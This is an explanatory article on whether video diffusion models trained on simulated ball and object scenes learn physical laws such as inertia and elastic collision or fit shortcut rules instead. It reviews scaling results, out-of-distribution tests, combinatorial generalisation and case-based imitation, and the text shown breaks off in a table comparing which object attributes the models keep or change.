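# Whether video models trained on synthetic physics learn the intended physical rules

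## What it means for a video model to learn a physical rule

A video generation model is a neural network that produces moving images. Many of these models can continue a clip from its opening frames. To continue a clip of a rolling ball correctly, a model has to predict the ball's motion, even though it was trained on videos and not on equations. Researchers want to know whether such models learn the physical law behind their training videos or some other pattern that fits the same videos. They usually train a model on simulated scenes that follow a law they chose, then test it on scenes that were not in the training videos.

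A small experiment shows the difficulty. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained a model on short videos of a ball crossing the screen at a constant speed, always between 2.5 and 4.0 units of length per second. Then they gave it the opening frames of slower balls. Take a ball moving at 1.5. No force acts on it, so by the law of inertia it should carry on at 1.5. That is the intended rule, and a network could have ended up with at least two others. It might move each ball at the nearest speed that occurs in the training videos. Or it might handle familiar speeds correctly and fall back on the average training speed for anything unfamiliar. (The restriction to unfamiliar speeds matters, since a network that gave every ball the average speed would fail on its own training videos.)

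| Rule | Prediction for a ball at 3.1 | Prediction for a ball at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the observed speed | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Move at the nearest trained speed | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Move at the average trained speed if the ball is unfamiliar | 3.1 | 3.25 |

The figure of 3.25 is based on training speeds spread evenly over the range. In a simulated world ten units wide, the three predictions for the slow ball are easy to tell apart within a second. But all three rules give the same answer on the training videos and on any new videos with speeds from the same range.

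This situation is called underspecification, meaning that several rules fit the training data but disagree on new cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. If we know only that x + y = 5, then x = 1 and x = 4 are equally good answers, and checking the sum again will not decide between them.

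### How a video diffusion model makes a clip

The ball model is a video diffusion model, which generates video by removing noise step by step. Its design follows *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), OpenAI's report introducing the video generator Sora. In it, OpenAI called scaling up such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". Kang and colleagues set out to test this claim.

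A clip of 32 frames at 128 by 128 pixels has more than half a million pixels, each with three colour values, and processing them all directly takes a lot of computation. So the designers first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the video into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels. *GRACE* (2026), a paper on compression for video generators, gives the common compression ratio as eight in height, eight in width and four in time, so each cell of the latent represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels over four frames.

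Compression could blur the motion under study. Kang and colleagues checked this by encoding and decoding true videos of a ball moving at constant speed, then measuring the ball's speed in the result. The average error was 0.0105, against 0.0099 for the original videos, so most of the error comes from the measurement itself and compression adds very little. They then froze the autoencoder and trained only the part that generates video.

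Training that part means spoiling clips and teaching a network to repair them. Write V for the latent of a real clip and ε for random noise of the same size. The training program mixes the two:

V_τ = √γ_τ · V + √(1 − γ_τ) · ε

Here τ is the noise level, not time within the video. As τ rises, γ_τ falls from 1 to 0, and the mixture goes from the clean clip to pure noise. The program cuts the noisy latent into small blocks of space and time and passes them to a transformer, a type of network in which the processing of each block can draw on every other block, even one from the opposite end of the clip. The transformer estimates how noise and clip make up the mixture, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error of that estimate.

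This error has no terms for speed, mass or energy, so the network gets better at modeling motion only to the extent that this helps it recover clean clips.

To generate a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and applies the transformer repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. The decoder then turns the finished latent into frames. Without further input, this would produce an arbitrary clip like those in the training set. To continue a particular scene, the experimenters also supply conditioning frames, which are the clip's opening frames padded with blanks to full length, and a mask of ones and zeros that marks which frames are real. Kang and colleagues supply three frames for moving balls because a single frame doesn't show how fast a ball is going. One frame is enough when everything in the scene starts at rest.

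### The hidden state and the frames

What would it mean for this machinery to contain a law? Kang and colleagues set the question up in terms of a hidden state z, a list of the numbers that fix the physical situation. For one ball on a line, z holds the position x and the velocity v. The state changes from one frame to the next by

z(t+1) = z(t) + δF(z(t))

where δ is the time between frames, 0.1 seconds in the ball videos, and F is the law. F takes a state and returns the rate at which each number in it is changing. For a ball at constant speed, F(x, v) = (v, 0): position changes at the rate v, and velocity does not change. A ball at x = 2.00 with v = 1.5 is therefore at 2.15 in the next frame and at 2.30 in the one after. For a falling ball, F also contains the downward pull of gravity as the rate of change of the vertical velocity. (The formula is then only approximate, since the ball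 speeds up a little within each tenth of a second.)

A rendering function R turns each state into a picture, so frame t is I(t) = R(z(t)). In the simulator, R is the drawing routine that puts a coloured disc at position x. The network receives the pictures but never z.

Kang and colleagues call the components of z "latent variables", but z is the hidden state, the simulator's own record of the scene. The autoencoder's latent is a compressed picture, which need not have a separate component for velocity. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes a similar distinction between the evolving world, the video of it, and the state that a model represents internally, which in general differs from the state of the world. It also distinguishes the coherence of a sequence of frames from the consistency of the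 world behind it. A ball that enters at 1.5 and then moves steadily at 3.25 looks coherent for almost the whole clip, even though its change in speed violates inertia.

We can check only the frames, so we have to judge whether a model has learned F by its behaviour. Kang and colleagues require correct predictions under any circumstances, including starting states far from those in training. Given the first c frames, the model defines a probability for every possible continuation, p(I(c+1), …, I(L) | I(1), …, I(c)), and each generated clip is a sample from this distribution. The simulated world is deterministic, so once the opening frames have fixed the state, the only correct continuation is the sequence of frames that R renders from the states F produces. A model that has learned F should give that continuation nearly all the probability, whatever the starting state.

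No experiment can test every starting state, so one clear failure shows that the model does not follow F everywhere, but even a thousand successes don't establish what it will do at an untested speed. Accurate predictions inside the training range can also come from a rule of quite another form. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to trace a circle. It produced a polygon with twelve corners, whose radius was off by at most 0.08. The polygon approximates a circle well enough for many purposes, but the network had learned only straight pieces, placed where the data required them.

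When a model generates the wrong motion, the frames alone also cannot show whether it never learned the rule or learned it but did not use it. In *A Chosen Future Can Still Be Rewritten*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) edited a network's internal activity and found that a model can generate the wrong motion while the information needed for the right one is still present inside it. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants correct videos, but it matters a good deal for any claim about what the network learned in training.

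Sometimes the frames do not show enough to determine what happens next. Kang and colleagues describe scenes in which a ball barely fits or barely fails to fit through a gap, with a size difference of about a pixel. Two different hidden states then produce nearly the same opening frames but lead to different outcomes, so a wrong continuation is not evidence that the model failed to learn F. The simpler ball scenes are designed to avoid this. For instance, all balls have the same density, so a ball's visible size determines its mass.

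### Three kinds of test

The tests that Kang and colleagues use fall into three classes, according to how the test scene relates to the training videos.

An in-distribution (ID) test draws new cases from the same ranges and combinations as the training data. If the training speeds run from 2.5 to 4.0, a ball at 3.1 is an ID case, even if no training video had exactly that speed. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test draws cases from outside those ranges or combinations, such as the ball at 1.5. Whether a case is ID or OOD depends on the training data. In another of their experiments, the training speeds run from 1 to 4, so a ball at 1.5 is an ID case.

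Combinatorial generalisation lies between these. If every red ball in training is small and every blue ball is large, a large red ball combines a colour and a size that appeared in training separately but never together. This case is strictly also out of distribution, but the colour and the size are each familiar. It is the more practical kind of novelty, because no collection of videos will include every combination of objects, though it might include most of the objects.

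Of the three tests, the ID test is the standard one in machine learning and the only one that cannot detect underspecification, because all the rules in the table above would pass it. In the ball experiments, the OOD errors were more than ten times the ID errors, which is a first sign that the distinction matters in practice.

### Why the data cannot choose the rule

Data alone cannot determine which rule a video model learns, because training scores a network only by its outputs on the training clips. Two rules that give the same outputs on all of those clips get the same score, so no procedure based only on the score can distinguish them. Adding a million videos of balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0 would not break the tie. Videos of slower balls would break it, but the same problem would arise for balls slower than those.

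Machine learning researchers encountered this problem in image recognition long before video. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a toy example in which they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned their positions and ignored what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule that succeeds on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change a shortcut. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the feature the network should use, and the paper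 notes that the "intended" solution is in the eye of the beholder.

Models learn some shortcuts because they improve the score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks carried extra information about the diagnosis, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse on the data it had. In the ball example, however, keeping the observed speed fits the training videos as well as the rival rules do, so the data don't favor a wrong rule. Something else must determine which rule the model learns, and it may be close to chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used to initialize them. The networks scored equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to probe what they had learned.

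A model's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it to four sources: the network's architecture, the choice of training data, the error that training minimises, and the procedure used to minimise it. The stars and moons example shows the role of architecture. The network that learned the location shortcut had connections from every pixel to every unit. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have learned it, because its design makes position hard to use. Some bias is unavoidable, since a network with no preference would have no reason to make any particular prediction for the ball at 1.5. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that a low average error on the training data cannot guarantee success out of distribution, and that designers must supply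 further information about the task.

Training tends to favour simple solutions, but whether keeping the speed is the simplest of the three rules depends on the network and its input. The common type of network that Rocha and colleagues analyse is built from straight-line pieces, and outside its training data it extends the last piece for ever, so it can continue a straight line but not a curve. "Speed out equals speed in" is a straight line, so a network that received speed as a number would have a fair chance of getting 1.5 right. A video model receives pixels instead. It has to work out the speed from shifts in a patch of colour and then draw the result, and the relation between the input pixels and the output pixels is not a straight line.

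Other networks behave more like the average-speed rule. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (a different Kang from that of the ball study), tested image and text models on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards a constant, close to the best single answer possible without seeing the input. When training minimises squared error, that answer is the average. They suggest that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, so the constants stored there largely determine the output. They also found exceptions and did not test video generators, so this is only a possible explanation for the ball results. The nearest-speed rule has a precedent in case-based generalisation, where a model imitates the training example most similar to the new case.

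### What simulation offers and what it costs

Most of these questions can't be answered with ordinary footage, because nobody knows the exact forces on a football in a home video or which speeds are missing from a collection of internet clips. With a simulator, the researchers write F and R themselves. Kang and colleagues used Box2D, a program for simulating two-dimensional mechanics, to make training sets of 30,000 to 3 million videos, and they could leave out any range of speeds. They also trained the generating network from scratch, because earlier training on internet video might have included similar scenes, making it impossible to tell whether a test case was new to the model.

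A simulator also makes the error measurable. A program finds the centre of the ball in each generated frame by averaging the positions of its coloured pixels, calculates the velocity from the change between frames, and compares it with the simulator's value. For the ball at 1.5, the nearest-speed rule would give an error of 1.0 and the average-speed rule an error of 1.75, so the measurement can show *which* wrong rule the model resembles. A viewer asked whether the clip looks plausible would probably accept both. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks because they tend to give a clip an overall score for motion or appearance. Its experiments use a suspended object whose position the researchers measure in millimetres, so they can test which laws a model has learned and under what conditions it applies them.

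The simulated videos give up realism. They show one or two coloured shapes on a plain background, with no texture, cloth, water or camera movement. Kang and colleagues left these out on purpose because they distract from the physics, and they expect real scenes to be harder because too many things vary at once for any training set to cover. That seems right, but everyday footage also contains slow and fast balls in every colour, and this variety may help a model choose between rules that fit a narrow simulation equally well. Geirhos and colleagues report something similar in robotics, where systems trained in simulation often fail in the real world because they have adapted to details of the simulator, and where varying the colours, textures and lighting helps a lot. If a model learns an unintended rule in a simulated test, that shows ordinary training permits the rule, but not how often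 a model trained on broad, messy video would learn it.

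## Moving and colliding balls: what more data and larger models improve

OpenAI presented scaling up as the way to build a simulator of the physical world, so Kang and colleagues tested the effect of scale. They trained the same kind of video diffusion model many times on the same kinds of scene, changing only the number of videos and the size of the network. If scale leads a model to learn the intended rule, errors on balls unlike those in training should fall as models and datasets grow. Errors on balls like those in training should also fall, but that would happen with almost any rule the model learned.

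### The tasks and the ranges

In the uniform motion task, a single ball crosses the screen horizontally at a constant speed. In the parabola task, a ball starts out moving horizontally and falls under gravity. In the collision task, two balls of different sizes approach each other along a line and bounce apart without losing energy.

Collisions take the most calculation. A perfectly elastic collision conserves both momentum and energy, and for balls of mass m₁ and m₂ with velocities v₁ and v₂ these two conditions fix the velocities afterwards:

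v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂)

v₂′ = [(m₂ − m₁)v₂ + 2m₁v₁] / (m₁ + m₂)

Mass grows with the area of the disc, so a ball of radius 1.4 is four times as heavy as one of radius 0.7. If the small ball moves right at 3 and the large one moves left at 1, then after the impact the small ball moves left at 3.4 and the large one moves right at 0.6. To draw this correctly, a network has to infer both speeds and both sizes from the opening frames.

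The simulated world measures ten units by ten. The same ranges apply to all three tasks:

| Quantity | Training and ID tests | OOD tests |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 and 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Speed | 1.0 to 4.0 | 0 to 0.8 and 4.5 to 6.0 |

The OOD tests mix several degrees of novelty. Uniform motion has about 2,400 OOD clips, in which the ball's size, speed, or both are unfamiliar. Collisions have about 4,800, in six groups that range from one unfamiliar radius to unfamiliar radii and speeds for both balls. The parabola tests never involve an unfamiliar force, because gravity is the same in every training and test video. Only the ball's size and horizontal speed are new.

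Kang and colleagues made training sets of 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos for each task by sampling from a grid over the training ranges. For a single ball, the grid varies only radius and speed. If each quantity takes the same number of values, 30,000 videos allow about 173 values of each, and neighbouring speeds differ by less than 0.02. A collision has four quantities, so 30,000 videos allow only about 13 values of each, and 3 million allow about 42. More videos sample the same ranges more finely but provide no direct evidence about a ball moving at a speed of 0.5 or 5.

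The networks come in four sizes, with 22.5, 89.5, 310 and 456 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each receives three conditioning frames. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 256 clips, or about 26 million clips, so each video was used about 850 times in the smallest set and eight or nine times in the largest. Tripling the number of steps gave similar performance, so it is unlikely that training stopped too early.

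### Measuring the error

The error for a clip is the average distance between the velocities that the tracking program finds in the generated frames and the simulator's own:

e = (1 / N|T|) Σᵢ Σₜ |vᵢ(t) − v̂ᵢ(t)|

N is the number of balls, T is the set of frames included in the error, and |T| is the number of those frames. vᵢ(t) is the velocity of ball i in the generated video, and v̂ᵢ(t) is its true velocity. If a ball should move at 5.0 but moves at 4.6 throughout, the clip has an error of 0.4.

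The program leaves out frames when a ball is partly off screen, because the centre of the visible pixels is then not the centre of the ball. For collisions, it counts only frames after the impact. The simulator delays every impact until after the fourth frame, so the conditioning frames show both balls moving freely.

Even on the simulator's own videos, the program gives an error of 0.010 for uniform motion, 0.012 for collisions and 0.021 for parabolas, so no model can be expected to have lower errors than these.

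### What happened as the scale grew

*Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* (Tang, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) lists the velocity errors for the three smaller networks on two of the tasks. These errors agree with the values Kang and colleagues give in their text.

| Parameters | Videos | Uniform motion, ID | Uniform motion, OOD | Collision, ID | Collision, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
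| 22.5 million | 30,000 | 0.022 | 0.435 | 0.027 | 0.187 |
| 22.5 million | 300,000 | 0.018 | 0.293 | 0.024 | 0.200 |
| 22.5 million | 3 million | 0.015 | 0.288 | 0.023 | 0.153 |
| 89.5 million | 30,000 | 0.017 | 0.433 | 0.030 | 0.241 |
| 89.5 million | 300,000 | – | 0.328 | 0.019 | 0.166 |
| 89.5 million | 3 million | 0.014 | 0.358 | 0.018 | 0.211 |
| 310 million | 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.270 |
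| 310 million | 300,000 | 0.014 | 0.385 | 0.016 | 0.173 |
| 310 million | 3 million | 0.012 | 0.427 | 0.015 | 0.161 |

(The dash marks a place where the table by Tang and colleagues repeats the row for 30,000 videos. The 0.328 next to it comes from Kang and colleagues.)

Larger models and more training data reduce the error on balls like those seen in training. For uniform motion, the error falls from 0.022 for the smallest network trained on the fewest videos to 0.012 for the 310-million-parameter network trained on the most, close to the floor of 0.010. The error on collisions also falls, though it starts further from its floor, as expected from the coarser grid.

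In the OOD columns, by contrast, error on uniform motion does not fall consistently with more data or larger networks. As its training data grew to 3 million videos, the 310-million-parameter network's OOD error rose from 0.378 to 0.385 to 0.427, the last about 34 times its error on familiar balls. The 89.5-million-parameter network's OOD error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. The smallest network had the lowest OOD error on this task. Kang and colleagues also trained the 456-million-parameter network on the 3 million uniform motion videos. It did no better on OOD balls, so they did not train it on the other two tasks.

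They conclude that scaling has little effect on OOD error or makes it worse, and that the variation is largely random. This is a fair summary of the results for uniform motion but a little too strong for collisions, where all three networks had lower OOD errors with 3 million videos than with 30,000, by about a quarter on average. Most of that gain had come by 300,000 videos, however, and the remaining errors were still 7 to 12 times the ID errors. The paper also gives only one figure for each combination of network and dataset. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights can differ a good deal on unusual inputs, so some of the variation in OOD error may be unrelated to scale.

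The large network's error of 0.427 is lower than rough estimates of the error it would make by strictly following either rival rule. A network that moved every ball of unfamiliar speed at the nearest training speed would be off by about 1.0 on average, if the tests cover the OOD speeds evenly. If a third of the test balls are unfamiliar only in size and cause no error, the overall average falls to about 0.7. Under the same assumptions, using the average training speed instead would give about 1.7. These estimates suggest that the large network carried some of the unfamiliar speed over into its video, though it did not follow the law of inertia.

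The average is also harder to interpret because, unless they specified otherwise, Kang and colleagues trained on horizontally flipped copies of the videos as well as the originals. In a separate test, such copies led some slow balls to reverse direction after the opening frames, and a few reversals can raise an average a lot.

If the network struggles to read speed from pixels, supplying the speed directly should help. Kang and colleagues tried this on collisions with the 89.5-million-parameter network. In addition to the frames, they gave one version the initial state as numbers and another a description of it in words. Neither addition made much difference on ID tests. On OOD tests, the version with numbers did slightly worse than the one with frames alone, and the version with words did much worse. They suspect that the extra inputs gave the networks more training-set detail to overfit.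 The numbers reached the network as learned codes mixed into its processing of the video, and it had no training examples of how to use the code for a speed of 5. A network of a different design might still benefit from receiving speed as a number.

Three frames contain enough information to solve the task, as Tang and colleagues showed with a program they had a language model write. The program tracks the ball's position and uses a physics simulator to continue the motion, so most of the answer was built in. After they fitted its few free parameters to ten videos, its OOD error on uniform motion was below 0.02.

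### Leaving out the middle speeds

The tests so far put the unfamiliar speeds at the two ends of the range. Kang and colleagues also made training sets that left out speeds in the middle. In the most extreme set, every ball moved either at 1.0 to 1.25 or at 3.75 to 4.0. Each set had 200,000 videos, so the sets differed in the speeds they covered, not in size.

When the model trained on the extreme set received the opening frames of a ball moving at a speed missing from its training data, it tended to generate a ball that was too slow or too fast, closer to one of the two groups it had seen. This is evidence against the idea that the model was falling back on the average training speed. That average is 2.5, at the centre of the gap, so falling back on it would have shifted the generated speeds towards the middle of the gap rather than away from it.

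With a smaller gap, the model correctly predicted motion at most of the missing speeds. Kang and colleagues then put part of the missing range back into the training set while keeping the number of videos the same, and this also restored correct prediction over much of the gap. Covering more of the range helped here, although adding more videos alone had not corrected the predictions for balls at the ends of the range.

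Filling in the narrow gap is a good practical result, but it is weak evidence about whether the model learned inertia or another rule, because the candidate rules give more similar speeds when the gap is smaller. A model that copied the nearest training speed would be off by at most 0.25 in a gap of 0.5, compared with up to 1.25 in the original gap of 2.5.

### Collisions inside and outside the convex hull

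A collision has two incoming speeds, so it is less clear when a new case lies between the training cases. One definition is that it lies inside their convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the training cases and has no dents or holes. Suppose the training set contains collisions at just three pairs of speeds: (1, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1). Their convex hull is the filled triangle with these corners. The pair (2, 2) lies inside, since it is the average of the three. The pair (3, 3) lies outside, even though each ball's speed is between 1 and 4.

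Kang and colleagues plotted the possible pairs of speeds as a square, cut one or more smaller squares out of it, and trained models on what was left. For each pair of speeds, they averaged the error after the impact over many combinations of ball sizes. Where training data surrounded a missing square, the error inside it was small and comparable to the in-distribution error. They report that this held even when the missing square was very large. Errors were large for pairs outside the convex hull of the training data.

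But being inside the hull cannot be enough on its own. In the one-ball experiment, the convex hull of the two groups of training speeds is the whole range from 1.0 to 4.0, yet the model still got balls at speeds like 2.5 wrong.

The difference may be that a hole in the square leaves every individual speed in the training set. If we remove the collisions in which both balls move at speeds between 2 and 3, balls at 2.5 still appear with slower or faster partners, so only the pairing is new to the model. In the gap experiment, no training ball moved at 2.5. The collision formula probably helps too. For two given masses, each outgoing velocity is a weighted sum of the incoming ones, so its graph over the square is a plane. A network that fills the hole smoothly from its edges will therefore get roughly the right values, even if it hasn't learned that momentum is conserved.

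### New combinations of familiar objects

Scale helped most in the test of combinatorial generalisation. Kang and colleagues ran this test in PHYRE, an existing two-dimensional simulator for physical puzzles, in which objects fall, collide, slide and tip over. Every scene contains a red ball and four kinds of object from a set of eight that includes grey balls, bars, a jar and a standing stick. Some of these objects are fixed and others can move. Each of the 70 possible choices of four kinds is a template, from which the simulator makes 100,000 videos by varying sizes and positions.

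They reserved ten templates for testing and trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of the others. Training on the set of six makes the test as hard as it can fairly be, because the model sees each kind of object interact with every other kind but sees very few of the larger groupings. The eight kinds of object form 28 pairs, each template contains six pairs, and the six chosen templates together include all 28.

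All the objects start at rest, so one conditioning frame is enough. The scenes were too complex for the smallest network, and even the larger ones needed a million training steps and a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels. With so many objects, there is no simple velocity error to calculate, so ten people watched the generated clips and judged from their first impression whether each obeyed the laws of physics. They saw 120 clips from the training templates and 100 from the reserved templates.

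| Parameters | Training templates | Training videos | Implausible clips, familiar templates | Implausible clips, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The number of templates and the size of the network affect results much more on new groupings of objects than on familiar ones. When trained on six templates, the large network produced convincing clips of groupings it had seen but failed on two thirds of the new ones, even though every object and every pair of objects in them had appeared in training.

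Kang and colleagues infer that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the volume of data. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because each added template came with 100,000 more videos. A cleaner comparison would spread the same 600,000 videos over 60 templates. Still, the model trained on six templates already did well on those six, so more videos of them would probably have added little.

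The judges' percentages measure plausibility, which is easier to achieve than correctness. Kang and colleagues sort the generated clips into those that match the simulation, those that depart from it but look reasonable, and those that are obviously wrong. Only the last group counts as implausible. If 10% of clips are rated implausible, the other 90% can still include some that depart from the simulation.

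Most of the best model's failures involve objects that disappear or change shape. A grey ball vanishes, or disappears from one place and reappears in another. A rigid bar breaks when a ball touches it and is whole again a few frames later. In other failures, a small jar hangs in the air or a fallen cross stands up again.

Smaller experiments suggest how models produce the successful combinations. In one, half the training clips showed a blue square moving steadily while a red ball stayed still, and the other half showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. When both moved at once in a test, the model generated both motions correctly. Another model learned from clips of two balls colliding and separate clips of a red ball bouncing off a wall. In a test where the balls collided near the wall, it generated the collision and then the rebound of the blue ball. But when the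 bouncing clips did not include the red ball, that ball sometimes vanished after the collision. Kang and colleagues think this happened because the model was imitating the bouncing clips.

### When a single pixel decides the outcome

The limited precision of the images can explain some of the plausible but incorrect clips, because the outcome depends on a difference of about one pixel, as with the ball that barely fits through a gap. In other scenes, a ball lands near the edge of a block, and a tiny difference in its horizontal position changes where it goes next. Kang and colleagues conclude that images alone may not be enough for accurate physical modelling.

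That is right for these scenes if accurate modelling means predicting the one outcome the simulator computed. A fairer standard would be whether the model generates each possible outcome about as often as it occurs among scenes that look the same. A video diffusion model can do this in principle, because it samples from a distribution over continuations. The published tests compare single clips with single simulations, so they do not measure whether it does.

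Ambiguity of this kind does not explain the errors on moving balls, because the unfamiliar speeds are plainly visible in the pixels. When Kang and colleagues ran their measuring program on true videos of OOD balls in uniform motion, the error was 0.0104, hardly more than on the familiar balls.

### Other architectures and other ways of looking

All the scaling results come from one design, the diffusion transformer, and the largest version has 456 million parameters, which is small for a video generator. To test whether the OOD failure was specific to their setup, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a publicly available generator trained on internet video, on uniform motion for 300,000 steps. Its ID error was 0.051 and its OOD error was 0.908, both higher than those of their own 89.5-million-parameter network. The gap between ID and OOD error therefore appears in a second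 architecture, and pretraining on internet video did not close it. But the model did not learn even the ID cases well, so this is a poor test of what a well-adapted pretrained model could do.

The autoencoder had already learned from large collections of real photographs and videos, so the experiment does not test learning physics from simulation alone. This earlier training seems unlikely to have caused the OOD failures, because the autoencoder preserves motion so accurately, but it may have made the ID task easier.

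Another group has found the same basic result. In *Learning How the World Evolves*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the small version of the diffusion transformer on similar ranges, as a baseline for a model with built-in equations of motion. For uniform motion at 256 by 256 pixels, the baseline's position error was 0.081 on familiar balls and 0.705 on unfamiliar ones. Its average OOD error grew with resolution, whereas Kang and colleagues found similar errors at 128 and 256 pixels.

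While the measurements above concern the videos that models generate, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) examines the internal activity of three pretrained video diffusion models as they process the parabola videos of Kang and colleagues. A simple linear formula applied to this activity recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and accounted for between 88 and 99 per cent of the variation in starting velocity, with the lowest figure for the smallest model. Kang and colleagues trained different networks, and a model that encodes the starting speed has not necessarily learned how the ball should move next. But if their networks encode similar information, then when a ball enters slowly and continues too fast, the error arises after the network has encoded its speed.

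## The rules the ball models followed instead

The average errors show that the networks broke the law of inertia on unfamiliar balls, but not which rule they followed instead. To find out, Kang and colleagues chose training videos so that different rules would produce visibly different clips. They concluded that the models show case-based generalisation, meaning that they imitate the most similar training example. The experiments show that particular training videos can change what a model does with an unfamiliar ball, but imitation is only one possible explanation.

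### A slow ball that turns round

For the reversal test, Kang and colleagues trained two models on videos of balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0. In the first model's videos, every ball moved from left to right. For the second model, they also mirrored videos during training, so balls moved in both directions. They then gave each model the first three frames of videos with slower balls, at speeds from 1.0 to 2.5.

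The model trained without mirrored videos kept every ball moving to the right but made the slow ones too fast, shifting their speeds towards the training range. A model would do this if it used either the nearest trained speed or the average one. The model trained with mirrored videos sometimes made a slow ball move right for the three opening frames, then turn round and travel left, although nothing had touched it.

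The mirrored videos are physically correct because inertia works the same way in both directions. A model that followed the law of inertia would treat a slow ball the same whether or not it was trained on these videos, but training on them introduced a new kind of error.

Kang and colleagues call the mirrored videos "deceptive" and suggest that the model took one of them as the closest match for the slow ball. But a training ball moving rightward is closer in velocity. A slow ball at +1.5, where plus means rightward, differs by 1.0 from a training ball at +2.5 and by 4.0 from one at −2.5. The rightward ball is also closer in the pictures if all three balls start from the same place. The screen has 12.8 pixels per unit of length, so over the three opening frames the slow ball moves about 4 pixels to the right, while the training balls move about 6 pixels, one to the right and the other to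 the left. The slow ball therefore ends up less than 3 pixels from the rightward ball and about 10 from the leftward one.

Kang and colleagues describe the reversals of slow balls as occasional, which suggests that the model uses motion when it compares a ball with training examples. If it compared only colour, size and position, a mirrored example could be as close as an unmirrored one, and about half of the slow balls should turn round. Their models in the scaling tests also trained on mirrored videos and moved familiar balls almost perfectly, so such models can detect direction at familiar speeds.

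Another explanation for the reversals doesn't depend on a closest training example. With mirrored videos, the training velocities form two groups, from −4.0 to −2.5 and from +2.5 to +4.0, and a slow ball falls in the gap between them. When Kang and colleagues left out the middle speeds in their earlier experiment, the model also shifted the speeds of balls in the gap towards one group or the other. A diffusion model starts each clip from random noise, so if the model gives both groups some probability after the opening frames, the noise may occasionally lead it to the wrong group. If so, reversals should become more common as the ball gets slower, reaching about half of clips for a ball that barely moves.

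The two training sets differed only in the mirroring, so the comparison shows that mirroring changed the model's behaviour on slow balls. Kang and colleagues did not trace a reversed ball back to particular training videos, so it remains unproven that the model retrieved a mirrored clip, or any clip. They also give no rate for the reversals.

### Case-based behaviour without copying

The idea of case-based generalisation comes from research on language models. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) calls a model case-based if it does much worse on a test question when the training examples near that question are removed. A model that has learned the rule should still do well without those examples. The term describes this behaviour and does not mean that the model is a program that looks up stored examples.

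They tested this on five kinds of arithmetic problem, including adding two numbers from 0 to 99. When they held out test sums at random, the language model GPT-2 got all of them right. They then held out the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, and trained the model on the rest. Its accuracy on the held-out sums fell sharply, although it had still seen more than 95% of all the sums.

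The collision experiment with missing squares of speeds had nearly the same design as the single-ball experiment with missing middle speeds, but the opposite result. By the test that Hu and colleagues propose, the collision model would count as rule-based in this experiment, while the single-ball model would count as case-based because it failed at the missing speeds.

A likely reason for the difference is the form of the answer. A language model has to produce exact digits, and 99 and 100 share no digits even though they are consecutive. For a video model, an error of a fraction of a pixel hardly matters, so it can pass the test just by interpolating smoothly between training examples. Failing the test shows only that a model depends on nearby training data. More evidence is needed to show that it mimics its closest training example.

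### Tests that swap colour, shape, size and speed

If models imitate similar examples, something must determine which examples count as similar. Kang and colleagues studied this with single objects in uniform motion, comparing four attributes two at a time. To compare colour with shape, they used training videos that showed only red balls and blue squares, with the same ranges of size and speed for both. The test videos opened with a blue ball or a red square.

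The intended rule is that an undisturbed object keeps all its attributes. But the training videos fit another rule equally well, that red objects are balls and blue objects are squares, and the model followed that one. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, it turned into a blue square immediately afterward, and a red square turned into a red ball. Kang and colleagues ran 1,400 of these tests and found no exceptions.

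Only the part of the generated clip after the opening frames resembles a training example. The clip as a whole doesn't, because no training video showed an object changing shape. By restoring a familiar combination, the model introduced a visible break in the video.

To compare colour with size, Kang and colleagues trained the model on videos of small red balls and large blue ones. In all 202 tests, the model changed the ball's size and kept its colour. For each of the other four pairs of properties, it also consistently kept one and changed the other. They then repeated some tests with ranges of sizes and speeds instead of two extreme values, and some with a different video compressor from the public generator CogVideo.

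| Pair | Attribute kept | Attribute changed | With ranges of values | With CogVideo's compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | Shape | – | – |
| Size and shape | Size | Shape | – | – |
| Speed and shape | Speed | Shape | – | Same result |
| Colour and size | Colour | Size | Slight changes in size | – |
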